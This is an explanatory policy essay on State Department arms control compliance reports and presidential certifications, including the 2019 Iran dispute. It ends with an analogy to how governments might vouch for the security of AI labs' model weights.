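# Arms control compliance reports and presidential certifications to Congress, and what they imply for certifying AI lab security

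## What a compliance report and a presidential certification are

Arms control agreements commit states to limit, give up or disclose certain weapons. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalog by the Congressional Research Service, defines arms control to include not only treaties but any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Because such cooperation is worth little if one side cheats, US law requires the executive branch (the President and the departments under him) to tell Congress whether other states are keeping their commitments. The executive branch does this mainly through two kinds of document.

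The compliance report is the State Department's annual report to Congress on whether the United States and other states keep their arms control commitments. A presidential certification is a signed statement to Congress that the conditions in a law are met, and it has a legal consequence, such as whether military aid or an export deal can go ahead. Much of the evidence behind both is secret, so a citizen who reads them sees the conclusion, perhaps with a page or two of reasoning, and has to take the rest on trust.

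### Why Congress asks

Congress asks for compliance reports and certifications because it votes on matters it cannot observe for itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Roles of the President and Congress* (1999) explains that the Constitution divides power over foreign policy between the two branches without settling which has the final say. The President heads the diplomats, the armed forces and the intelligence services, and the executive branch negotiates arms control agreements. The Senate votes on treaties, and Congress as a whole funds and oversees the agencies that monitor them. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes the same roles for whatever follows it. Congress also writes the sanctions laws against governments that spread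 nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. When senators decide whether a treaty is worth keeping or whether a partner has earned its aid, they therefore depend on the executive branch for the facts, even though they are voting on that branch's policy.

Certifications in foreign affairs became common in the 1970s, when Congress began to reassert itself after two decades of relative deference. In *Presidential Certifications in U.S. Foreign Policy Legislation*, the law professor Mark Chinen (1999) counted more than one hundred provisions that called for them, on subjects including cocaine and American soldiers missing in Vietnam. He gives the executive's advantage in gathering information as one reason for the design. Another is that a certification moves the burden and risk of a hard decision from Congress to the President, who is then answerable if, for example, aid goes to a government that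 turns out to be building a bomb.

The arrangement has a drawback, which Chinen illustrates with a 1997 law on fuel oil for North Korea. Before the money could go out, the President had to certify, among other things, that North Korea was complying with its nuclear agreement with the United States. If Congress disagreed with his certification, it could hold hearings, but it would have to find enough evidence to answer an administration that controls the intelligence agencies. Chinen also thinks courts would be highly unlikely to review such a certification.

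### The compliance report

A compliance report consists mainly of findings, each of which is a formal conclusion about one state and one agreement. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) defines the grades of finding at the start. A violation is an act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a state's obligations under a legally binding agreement. A compliance concern is a weaker finding, in which the government has reason to believe that a state may have broken its obligation, but the facts or the law remain uncertain and it has reached no determination. For political commitments, which are not legally binding, the Department uses "adherence" instead of "compliance". The distinction matters more as treaties lapse and leaders rely on joint statements instead, as those of the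 United States, Russia and China did in Shenzhen in November 2026.

The State Department's finding on North Korea uses both vocabularies. The Department concluded that North Korea was in violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. It also concluded that North Korea was "not adhering" to the joint statement of the 2018 Singapore summit, a political text. On Burma, the Department wrote that the available evidence does not support a conclusion that the country violated the NPT in 2024, but that the United States "remains concerned" about its lack of transparency over past nuclear work. This finding does not clear Burma, and a yes-or-no format could not have recorded it.

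None of these grades automatically triggers a penalty. Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the report to recommend ways to repair damage to US security and reduce compliance problems, but the President and Congress decide how to respond. Their response can take years. In July 2014 the State Department found Russia in violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, but the United States stayed in the treaty until August 2019.

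By law, the State Department needs the concurrence, or agreement, of the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the country's intelligence agencies, on the compliance report. If the Department wanted to call a missile test a violation and the Director did not agree, it could not send Congress that finding as the law prescribes. The Secretary of Defense only has to be consulted.

A compliance report has an unclassified version, which the public can read, and a classified annex, which only cleared readers in Congress and government can see. The State Department says that some findings and concerns may appear only in annexes marked SECRET or TOP SECRET. The absence of a finding from the public version therefore does not prove that a state is complying. In February 2026, US officials accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, but the public report of April 2025 had not mentioned any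 such testing in China, as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes.

### The certification

Congress can write a statute that forbids or requires some action unless the President signs a certification that a stated condition holds. For years, military aid to Pakistan depended on the President certifying that the country did not "possess a nuclear explosive device". The President can attach a memorandum full of caveats, but the legal effect depends only on whether he signs.

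The President may have to certify a factual condition or a policy condition. A factual condition is one that evidence can show to be true or false. Chinen's clearest example comes from a law on aid to Afghanistan, which required the President to certify that the Afghan government had apologized officially and assumed responsibility for the death of Adolph Dubs, the American ambassador killed in Kabul in 1979. A policy condition depends on the President's judgment. For example, the President had to certify that producing a certain type of chemical munition was "essential to the national interest", which no evidence could prove false.

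Chinen adds a class of certifications that mix fact and judgment, and disputes tend to arise over these. In 1991, a law on anti-drug aid required a determination that Peru's army and police were not engaged in "a consistent pattern of gross violations" of human rights. The killings and disappearances were matters of fact, but deciding how many made a pattern, and how bad each had to be, took judgment. The State Department signed the determination and announced $95 million in assistance. Human rights advocates replied that the determination had no basis, and the dispute ended in a compromise that delayed $10 million.

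Even a condition that looks factual may concern a different fact from the one the reader assumes. In January 1998 the Clinton administration certified that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping other states acquire nuclear explosives, which opened the way for American companies to sell China civilian nuclear technology. Taken literally, the certification was true if China gave the assurances, even if it didn't mean them. According to press reports Chinen cites, US officials discovered and stopped secret talks between China and Iran that same month about chemicals that can be used to enrich uranium.

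Many of these laws also contain a waiver, a power to set aside the penalty for a failed condition. Under the drug laws of the 1990s, for example, the United States had to withhold half its bilateral aid from any major drug-producing or drug-transit country, and vote against development bank loans to it, unless the President issued a certification. The President could certify either that the country had "cooperated fully" with the United States or taken adequate steps of its own, or that the "vital national interests" of the United States required the aid to continue. The second option was effectively a waiver, since it let aid flow to a country that had failed the first test. In 1997 Pakistan, Belize and Lebanon were certified on national interest grounds. Mexico was certified as fully cooperating, a few weeks after the arrest of its top drug enforcement officer on suspicion of taking bribes.

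| | Compliance report | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | The Secretary of State prepares it, the Director of National Intelligence concurs, the President submits it | The President, or an official to whom he has delegated the power |
| Form of the answer | A graded finding on each state and agreement | A signature, or no signature |
| Room for doubt | The category "compliance concern" | Only in the wording of the condition |
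| What follows | Recommendations, which the President and Congress may ignore | The consequence that the statute prescribes, unless the President uses a waiver |

A compliance report and a certification can overlap. When the Senate consented to New START, it asked for a yearly report on the treaty with a certification that Russia was in compliance, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The same officials therefore had to both describe the evidence to Congress and certify that Russia was complying.

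### Where the evidence comes from

The U.S. State Department describes its sources in general terms, as intelligence collection, cooperative verification, open sources, diplomacy, and whatever the country under suspicion chooses to provide. These include satellite photographs of missile sites, seismic recordings of underground explosions, intercepted messages, on-site inspections, and declarations in which a state lists what it holds. Analysts often have to work from limited evidence. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the international nuclear inspectorate, indicated that a North Korean reactor had stood idle from mid-August to mid-October. Its experts judged this long enough to change the fuel, and the State Department read it as consistent with continued production of material for bombs. The government withholds much of its other evidence because a state that learns how the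 United States found something out can close off the source, for example by no longer talking on a tapped line. The alleged Chinese test shows the same problem with a physical sensor. The official quoted in The Washington Times (2026) said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan detected the explosion, while another official, in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), accused China of "decoupling", which means muffling a blast, typically by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A tester who knew the smallest explosion the station could detect would also know how much muffling he needed.

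### Why the question arises for AI labs

An AI lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, has its own secret to keep in its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A lab may say that its weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service. Governments, customers and rival labs all have reasons to want to know whether that is true, but they cannot tell from outside. Even a theft would not settle the question, because copying leaves the original file in place and the lab may not notice.

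The proof that a lab is secure would include the layout of its network, the results of staged break-ins, a list of unrepaired weaknesses and the names of the people with access. Publishing it would give valuable information to foreign intelligence services. A government that wants to vouch for a lab therefore has reason to use the form that arms control has used for decades, in which officials examine the evidence in secret and give everyone else a short judgment.

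The comparison between arms control and AI lab security has limits. In arms control, the secrets are mostly about how the United States monitors another state, and that state is an adversary with every reason to obstruct. With a lab, the secrets are about how the lab defends itself. The lab can give the examiner access, so evidence should be easier to get, but it also has a financial stake in the result, so the examiner should be harder to shield from pressure. "No foreign service can steal these weights" is hard to certify for almost the same reason as "Pakistan does not possess a bomb". Both are claims that something is absent, and an examiner who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

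Any summary judgment of this kind, whether about arms control or AI lab security, raises three questions: whether it was correct, as far as later evidence can show; whether the public version conveyed it fairly, including the doubts; and whether the penalty attached to it pushed officials toward a convenient answer. A government may be right about a violation and still publish too little for any outsider to tell. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* makes this complaint in its full title, which describes the report as "offering little evidence". Distortion is the hardest of the three to establish, because officials seldom admit to it. When the administration certified Mexico in 1997, State Department officials insisted that they had applied only the standards in the statute. Chinen notes that at the same press conference the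 Secretary of State reminded the public how important good relations with Mexico were.

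## How the State Department's annual compliance report is written

Section 2593a of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, titled *Annual Report to Congress*, sets the rules for the compliance report. Congress amended the section six times between 1994 and 2015, and most of the amendments made it harder for an administration to omit awkward information.

### From the first draft to Congress

The President has to send the report to Congress by April 15 each year. The Secretary of State, who prepares it, needs the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence and must also consult the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy, whose department looks after the country's nuclear warheads, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer. (The text still names the Director of Central Intelligence, but a later law passed that role to the Director of National Intelligence.)

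One bureau leads the work within the State Department, which describes its own contribution as policy advice and legal expertise, while the intelligence agencies supply the underlying facts. A finding therefore combines a set of facts with a reading of the agreement, and either can be in doubt. For example, Iran has a duty to give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the design of any new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran openly says that it has suspended this rule, and the IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend it alone. The facts are hardly in dispute, so the finding depends on the law. In the case of Chinese military research on toxins, the treaty clearly bans developing toxins as weapons, but the United States is unsure what the research is for, so the finding depends on the facts.

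The intelligence chief has been able to hold up the report by withholding concurrence only since 1998, when Congress rewrote the section of law that governs it. Until then, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate body, wrote the report and consulted the Secretary of State and the Director of Central Intelligence. Congress then abolished the agency and moved its work to the State Department, effective April 1999. State's diplomats negotiate with the governments whose compliance is covered in the report, so the concurrence requirement looks like a check on the department, although the amendment notes contain no explanation for it. The section does not provide for publishing a dissent when officials disagree, as they did over Iran in 2019.

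The Secretary of Defense has no such veto. Under a 2014 law, he notifies the President if he has substantial reason to believe that a foreign activity poses a significant threat, may be inconsistent with an arms control treaty, and is missing from the report.

Congress requires the report to set out the administration's arms control objectives for the coming year and the state of current negotiations. The report must also assess the conduct of the United States and of other countries, discuss serious breaches of binding promises not to spread nuclear explosives, and identify every open question about another country's compliance. For each country whose compliance it doubts, State must describe the issue and the attempts to resolve it, assess any damage to US security, and recommend steps. The public version of April 2025 covers only part of this. It has no chapter on objectives or negotiations,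 and its nuclear and biological entries have no heading for damage to US security. State may have sent that material separately or put it in an annex.

Since the 1998 rewrite, State must also summarize in detail, at least in the classified annexes, what the intelligence agencies reported and concluded about possible breaches by other countries. This is probably the most useful safeguard in the section for readers with a clearance, who can compare State's finding with the agencies' conclusion and see whether State made it stronger or weaker. The public cannot make that comparison. Congress has also expanded the list of recipients. Until 2013 the President addressed the report to the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He now sends it to six committees, three in each chamber, which handle foreign affairs, the armed forces and intelligence.

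The report mainly covers the previous calendar year, and in 2002 Congress moved its deadline from January 31 to April 15. A breach in January 2024 might therefore not have reached Congress through the report until April 2025, fifteen months later. When Congress wanted faster news of Russian missiles that broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, it passed a separate law in 2017 that required the Director of National Intelligence to report any new breach within fifteen days of determining that it had occurred.

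### Four rules against evasion

Congress has a rule against each of four ways an administration can soften the report without writing anything false: omitting a doubt, dropping an old accusation, repeating the same complaint every year without acting on it, and not sending the report at all.

Since 1999, the State Department has had to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance with their agreements with the United States, in unclassified form as far as practicable. The word "practicable" weakens this rule, because the officials who might prefer silence also decide what is practicable to publish.

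Under the same 1999 law, if a report since 1995 has raised a significant issue, every later report must discuss it until the matter is settled and the administration has explained the outcome to Congress in detail. The 2025 edition, for example, still reports Syria's failure to declare a reactor at al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in September 2007, even though State had no new information for 2024.

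In the 2019 edition of the compliance report, the State Department accused Chinese companies of supplying missile programs in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan with items restricted under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement now of 35 countries. The U.S. State Department (2023) still included a section on China under that regime, and wrote that most of the cases it had raised with Beijing in 2022 remained unresolved. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that neither the 2024 nor the 2025 edition addresses Chinese missile transfers. The 2025 chapter on the regime is a single page that describes the arrangement and contains no accusations against any country or company.

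The trade had continued. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the same research paper, cited other State Department reports from 2024 and 2025 that described Chinese firms working to supply weapons technology to North Korea, Iran and Pakistan.

It is less clear whether State broke the 1999 rule. The rule on old issues covers questions about "agreements", but the missile regime is a voluntary commitment. Congress used the phrase "agreements or commitments" elsewhere in the section but not there. State may also have moved the discussion into an annex, since the rule doesn't require the discussion to be public. Still, anyone who read only the public versions could easily have thought the issue had gone away.

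The oldest of the four rules, from 1994, applies when the President reports in two consecutive years that a country is not in full compliance with its binding nonproliferation commitments to the United States. The second report must assess what actions are necessary to "compensate" for the violations. Congress did not define the word, but presumably meant steps by the United States to offset the harm. The rule requires only the assessment, and the public version of the 2025 report shows little sign of one. In it, State wrote that Syria "remains in violation" of the NPT and described its diplomacy at the IAEA, but did not say what would compensate for the violation.

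Congress dealt with late and missing reports last. The U.S. State Department had issued the 2010 edition in late July and the 2014 edition in July. In 2013 Congress began to require a yearly briefing on the report by May 15. In 2015 it replaced the briefing with a requirement that applies if the President misses the April deadline. The Director of National Intelligence must then send the committees his own detailed assessment of other countries' conduct by June 15. An administration that withholds the report to avoid an embarrassing finding therefore leaves the Director to write an assessment that needs nobody's concurrence. His assessment is narrower than the report, since he does not have to judge the United States, assess damage or recommend anything.

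According to *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020), State released only an executive summary of its findings in mid-April 2020, and COVID-19 had reportedly delayed the full text. Congress did not specify whether a summary is enough to stop the June duty, but it did ask for "detailed" assessments, which a summary can hardly provide.

### The scale of findings

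The two grades for treaties, violation and compliance concern, each have a counterpart for political commitments.

| | Legally binding agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The United States has determined that a state broke it | Violation, or "non-compliance" | Non-adherence |
| The United States has reason to suspect a breach, but facts or law remain uncertain | Compliance concern | Adherence concern |

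The scale has no grade for compliance, and the report omits most countries that keep their agreements. The State Department also makes no findings that are only about what a country might do in the future. The scale therefore measures whether a country has broken a rule, not how dangerous it is.

### The April 2025 edition

The public version of the 2025 edition is 51 pages long. It starts with the conduct of the United States, then covers other countries by type of weapon: nuclear, missile, chemical, biological and conventional. A typical country entry has sections on the finding, the conduct behind it, the analysis, and efforts to resolve the problem. For New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, State refers readers to separate reports, which it appends. The Senate required those reports when it consented to the treaties.

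The administration changed in January 2025, after the events but before the report. State noted in the introduction that the activities covered took place under the previous administration, and that the new one would assess later developments in light of its own approach to arms control. A statement like this makes it easier for a new government to sign findings it inherited. It also suggests that the approach of the government in office has some effect on the findings.

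#### Burma

The finding on Burma neither declares a violation nor clears the country, and it rests entirely on old concerns. State refers readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for details and reports nothing new under the headings for conduct and analysis. The concern has remained in the report for more than a decade, and it will be hard to remove because US contact with the government fell sharply after the 2021 military coup. State says it is planning for talks with a future civilian government that might explain what happened.

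The finding fits neither "violation" nor "compliance concern" very well. State did not call it a violation, and the definition of a compliance concern refers to conduct during the reporting period, while the doubt here is about past work. The drafters evidently use more gradations than they define.

#### Iran

The State Department assessed that Iran did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024, but found it in violation of Article III of the NPT, which requires it to accept safeguards (the IAEA's inspections and accounting checks). It based this finding on Iran's refusal to hand over design information for new facilities and its failure to cooperate with the IAEA's investigations. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at two undeclared sites, Turquzabad and Varamin, and Iran had not adequately explained them. Iran also had not accounted for a discrepancy of about 30 kilograms of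 natural uranium linked to old experiments at a laboratory.

The most alarming fact in the Iran entry, the country's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, has no grade. The IAEA estimated that in October 2024 Iran held 182.3 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. State wrote that Iran had no credible peaceful purpose for its highly enriched uranium. But producing enriched uranium does not by itself violate the NPT, so State could only describe the stockpile as putting Iran in a better position to build a bomb. Someone who read only the grades would learn that Iran had broken the inspection rules but would not learn about the stockpile.

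#### Russia

The State Department used the strongest language available on biological weapons, assessing that Russia maintains an offensive biological warfare program and violates Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention. Article I bans such weapons, and Article II requires states to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful use.

The public evidence does not establish the State Department's conclusion that Russia is violating the Biological Weapons Convention. State points out that President Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons program, and that Russia has never shown that it dismantled the program. Russia repeats in its yearly declarations under the convention that it has nothing new to declare. State also describes expensive renovations in 2024 at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses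 into weapons. This evidence gives good reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the institute is working on weapons now, since a renovated virus laboratory could also serve defensive research, which the convention allows. State may well have better evidence, and it mentions that more information may be available at a higher classification, but the public has to take the finding of a violation on trust.

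#### China

State gave China the lower grade under the same convention. It was concerned about Chinese toxin research with possible military uses, including work on marine toxins that China leaves out of its declarations. State also assesses that China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but lacks enough information to determine whether China ever eliminated it.

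Russia and China both filed incomplete declarations, and neither has proved that it destroyed its old program. State treats this lack of proof as part of the case for a violation by Russia, but as uncertainty in China's case. The difference is defensible if the United States has secret evidence of a current Russian program and none of a Chinese one, and Yeltsin's admission also helps justify it. But the public version does not explain how much evidence is needed to move a country from one grade to the other.

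The entry is also somewhat inconsistent. The finding is that China "previously" engaged in activities with potential weapons applications, but the analysis describes Chinese military medical institutions doing such research in 2024. A reader cannot tell whether State meant to soften the finding or left in an old sentence.

The report's qualifications can disappear when others describe it. The State Department wrote that China is "probably" capable of using publicly available artificial intelligence tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. The Washington Times (2025), citing the compliance report, said that China's military "is using" artificial intelligence as part of the effort. The newspaper had turned a qualified judgment about capability into a statement about current activity, even though the original report was public.

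### How the United States grades itself

The State Department found the United States in compliance with all of its arms control obligations in 2024. Some of this finding has outside support. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international inspectorate, verified the destruction of the declared American chemical weapons stockpile, which ended in July 2023. On much of the rest, the executive branch judges its own compliance. For example, the Defense Department's review groups oversee the department's compliance.

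Congress asked for a list of the substantive questions raised about American conduct during the year and any corrective action. The chapter on US compliance in the public version names no such questions. State writes only that when other countries formally raised a "legitimate" concern, the United States carefully reviewed the matter "to confirm" that its actions were in compliance, wording that seems to assume the result of the review. The requirement to summarize the intelligence in detail applies only to other nations, so it does not fill this gap.

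In 2023 the United States began withholding New START data updates, notifications and missile telemetry from Russia, and it stopped facilitating Russian inspections. The State Department classes these steps as lawful countermeasures against Russia's own violations, and adds that the United States stayed within the treaty's limits on weapons. That may well be correct, since international law allows a proportionate and reversible response to another party's breach. But the United States had found Russia in violation for refusing inspections. Similar conduct can thus be judged compliant or noncompliant depending on who broke the rules first, and here the United States, one of the two parties, decided who had.

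### The 2026 edition and the new bureau

The office that drafts the report has been renamed and reorganized several times. In 2010 it was the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, and by 2020 it was the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The U.S. State Department (2024) named the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability as the lead, and that bureau also led the 2025 edition.

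In July 2025 the State Department merged that bureau with the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, according to Under Secretary of State DiNanno's testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026). The new bureau has presumably inherited the compliance report. Christopher Yeaw led the new bureau in June 2026, according to *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026).

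DiNanno presented the merger as a way to end friction between the two old bureaus, which had often been "at odds with each other". The merger probably improves most of the bureau's work, but it might not improve compliance findings if arguments between the two offices used to expose weak evidence before the draft reached the intelligence agencies.

Neither a 2026 edition nor a substitute report from the Director of National Intelligence has come to light. When the Congressional Research Service discussed Chinese missile transfers on May 19, 2026, more than a month after the deadline, the newest edition it mentioned was from 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the Director was required to send Congress a substitute, because that depends on whether the President submitted the report to the six committees by April 15, and the President can do that before the State Department publishes anything.

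## Who controls the text: the 2019 dispute over Iran and the rules that protect technical judgments

In 2019, officials argued over what to tell Congress about Iran in the compliance report, and several of them described the dispute to reporters. As a result, outsiders know an unusual amount about how the State Department produced that edition.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal under which Iran limited its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. Shortly before that, Israel's prime minister announced that Israel had seized a large archive of documents from Iran's past nuclear weapons program. In January 2019 the US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was keeping the deal and not building a bomb. JNS's *US intel officials contradict Trump on Iran nuclear assessment* (2019) noted that this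 contradicted the President. The compliance report due that April had to address the same questions, and the Director of National Intelligence had to concur with it.

### How the dispute unfolded

The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance drafted the report. Assistant Secretary Yleem Poblete, a non-career appointee according to the State Department's *Yleem D. S. Poblete*, led the bureau. She answered to Under Secretary Andrea Thompson, who had been Vice President Pence's national security adviser.

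State sent the report to Congress on April 15, the legal deadline. The next day it posted an unclassified version on its website and then took it down. It reappeared on April 17 without explanation. That day, *Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report* (Landay and Mohammed, 2019) cited five sources who said that intelligence agencies and some State officials thought the text was slanted against Iran. The report reminded several of the sources of the exaggerated intelligence that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

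The sources were all anonymous, and some alleged bias while others alleged incompetence. Three said the report was so short because Poblete and Thompson disagreed about it. Two said Poblete had tried to include news stories and opinion pieces in a document that normally rests on legal analysis of intelligence. (A speaker in FDD's *Crisis of Compliance* (2017), the transcript of a think-tank event, said the bureau employs physicists, seismologists and former inspectors for this work.) A former official said a draft of the public version had contained classified information, and called the affair "a big food fight within the department over an initially inadequate draft".

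State replied that its judgment on Iran was based on "careful assessment of all relevant information." It said it had published the short text to meet the April 15 deadline and would release a fuller one after reviewing what it could declassify. It did not comment on the internal dispute.

The deadline does not fully explain why State posted the report that week. *Cooking the WMD Books*, a Just Security article by a former official of the drafting bureau, points out that the law set a deadline for sending the report to Congress but did not require State to post anything then. The article also notes other signs of haste. State posted the report as an editable word-processor file with grammatical mistakes, and there was no indication that it had consulted allies or the countries discussed, as it had in the past.

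Poblete soon resigned. Breaking Defense's *Poblete's Resignation Weakens State's Security Bench* (2019) reported a rumor, which it could not confirm, that Thompson forced Poblete out because Thompson believed she had "fiddled with the facts" on Iran. The rumor may matter less than a detail in *US Arms Control Official Resigns*, from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, which quoted a State official as saying that Thompson's office was now demanding sign-off "much earlier in the clearance process". If so, State responded to a political appointee's draft by having her political superior's office supervise more closely. That may have improved the draft, but it did not give the intelligence agencies any more control over it.

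On May 16, three Democratic committee chairmen wrote to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to complain that the public version of the report had shrunk to 12 pages, from 45 in 2018 and 54 in 2017 (U.S. Congress 2019). The chairmen had also found dozens of paragraphs marked "(U)", for unclassified, in the classified annex, where State's officials mark each paragraph with its level of secrecy. Many resembled passages that State had published in earlier years. The declassification review could therefore hardly explain why State had left those paragraphs out of the public version.

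The chairmen asked for a briefing and documents by May 23. They wanted to know which offices had drafted the report, what part political appointees had played in finalizing it, what feedback other agencies had given, and whether any findings had changed. State missed the deadline, according to a congressional aide quoted in Reuters' *U.S. State Department Misses Deadline To Explain Iran Arms Control Report* (2019). Another official told Reuters that the chairmen would be invited to a briefing, but the aide said no invitation had arrived.

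The chairmen had little leverage. They could not count on the June assessment from the Director of National Intelligence, since State could argue that its twelve pages had met the April deadline. Congress also does not always press for the report. According to Just Security, the George W. Bush administration produced only two editions, in 2001 and 2005, and Republicans in Congress were generally quiet about it. In 2019 the opposition party controlled the House and had its own reasons to object.

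State published the fuller text on August 22, according to *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019). The United States had left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on August 2, so the public finding on Russia's 2018 conduct under the treaty, which was missing in April, came out after the withdrawal it was supposed to help justify.

### The Iran passage in three versions

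According to Just Security, the 2018 edition analyzed Iran's past compliance with the NPT in detail and affirmed that Iran was fulfilling its obligations under the JCPOA. Earlier editions had also combined favorable and unfavorable findings. The State Department's *2015 Report on Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control* (2015) found that Iran remained in violation of the NPT but had fulfilled its commitments under an interim nuclear deal.

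In April 2019 the U.S. State Department reduced its discussion of Iran's nuclear program to one paragraph. It wrote that Iran had kept the archive and had kept many scientists from the old weapons program working together under their former leader. State said this raised "serious questions" about whether Iran wanted to preserve the option of restarting the program. The rest is mostly conditional. New weapons work could be a violation, and so could undeclared nuclear material, "were any" to exist. State mentioned the JCPOA only to warn that key restrictions would begin to expire in 2025. It left out the intelligence agencies' judgment that Iran had stopped its weapons program in 2003.

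The August text has about five pages on Iran. In it, the U.S. State Department restored the agencies' judgment, first published in a 2007 estimate, and added their view that Iran was "not currently undertaking the key nuclear weapons development activities". It also acknowledged that Iran's old NPT violations "remain resolved as of the end of 2015", but described Iran's conduct under the JCPOA "without making adherence assessments".

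The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) lists the main passages that State added between the 2018 edition and August 2019. The passage on the 2007 estimate is not on the list, so the 2018 edition probably contained it too.

| | 2018 edition | April 2019 | August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' judgment that Iran stopped its weapons program in 2003 | Probably included | Omitted | Included |
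| Earlier NPT violations | Analyzed in detail | Omitted | Described as resolved, with new doubts |
| Whether Iran kept the JCPOA | Affirmed | Omitted | Deliberately left unassessed |
| The seized archive | Not covered | Raises "serious questions" about Iran's intentions | Suggests that Iran kept the files to aid a future weapons decision |

The August text is more reassuring about what Iran was doing in 2018, but harsher about its intentions and honesty. In April, State asked whether Iran had meant to keep its options open. In August, it wrote that the evidence suggested Iran had "deliberately preserved" the information for that purpose. It also raised the possibility, absent from the April paragraph, that Iran had actively deceived international inspectors. In April, State had discussed undeclared material only as a hypothetical. It now wrote that information acquired in 2018 "could suggest"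 concealment of past nuclear activities, raising serious questions about compliance with the NPT's inspection rules.

State could have assessed Iran's conduct under the JCPOA for the first four months of the year under review. The law covers commitments in which the United States takes part, and the United States took part in this one until May 8, 2018. The withdrawal gave State an argument for not judging Iran's conduct under the deal at all. Because State chose not to assess even those first months, both versions of the 2019 report left out that Iran had been keeping the deal, although the intelligence agencies had already said so in public.

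### The charge that Pompeo's aides softened the report

In August a reporter published the opposite accusation in *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence* (Rosen, 2019). Rosen wrote that an earlier draft had described intercepted communications that reportedly showed Iran trying to obtain items associated with nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. Rosen also reported that State had responded to the controversy by moving the report from Poblete's old bureau to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

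The August text has no such account of intercepts. Its closest equivalent is a sentence about Iran's continuing interest in "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that could help it build advanced centrifuges. That sentence may be what remains of the stronger passage, or it may refer to something else.

The cut may have an innocent explanation, since governments routinely keep intercepts out of public documents to protect the source. If the classified annex still contained the evidence, Congress lost nothing. But State could have written that Iran had sought items for a weapon without revealing how the US knew. Leaving out that conclusion changed what the public learned about Iran.

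At a press conference on August 21, a reporter asked why the State Department did not regard the secret archive as a violation in itself (*Department Press Briefing*, 2019). Spokeswoman Morgan Ortagus declined to answer from the podium, in case she disclosed something classified, and promised to follow up. She also said that the report included no developments after its submission on April 15. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation shows that the chapter on nuclear testing cites remarks the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency made on May 29, so someone revised the text after April. An outsider therefore can't assume that the August wording on Iran matches the classified report Congress received four months earlier.

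Both accusations could be true. Poblete's bureau may have produced a draft that was too hard on Iran, and Pompeo's aides may then have cut some evidence that deserved to stay. If State did take the report away from the bureau, the change was temporary. Kimball's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* names the usual bureau as the author of the following year's summary. State could not make such a transfer today because it merged the two bureaus in 2025.

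### What the wording can prove

The best evidence of slant in the April text is that it omits the intelligence agencies' judgment that Iran was not building a bomb. Secrecy cannot explain the omission, since the judgment had been public since 2007. Lack of space is not a good explanation either, because the judgment would have taken one sentence and State found room for a long discussion of how to interpret the NPT. That discussion warned that "otherwise ostensibly innocuous activities" could indicate a violation. A reader who came to the Iran paragraph after that warning, unaware of the agencies' judgment, would have been inclined to suspect the worst.

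Other omissions do not fit the theory of a deliberate campaign. The same text left out Russia's violation of the INF Treaty, the administration's main public reason for withdrawing from it. Officials editing only to support policy would surely have kept that. A bad draft and a deadline probably caused part of the problem in April.

Readers also cannot tell from the wording who made a cut, or why, or whether the Director of National Intelligence concurred in the twelve pages or only in the classified report behind them. Concurrence gives weak protection against this sort of slant. Almost every sentence in the April paragraph is either true or conditional, so a Director could accept each one and still think the paragraph misleading. The law gives him no way to attach a correction, so he can only withhold concurrence from the entire report, which would be a drastic response to one missing sentence.

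The State Department's wording made the problem worse. "Serious questions" is not one of its categories for compliance findings, so a reader cannot tell whether the phrase means a compliance concern, which has a definition, or something weaker. Officials who lacked the evidence or the agreement needed for a formal finding could use the phrase to leave much the same impression.

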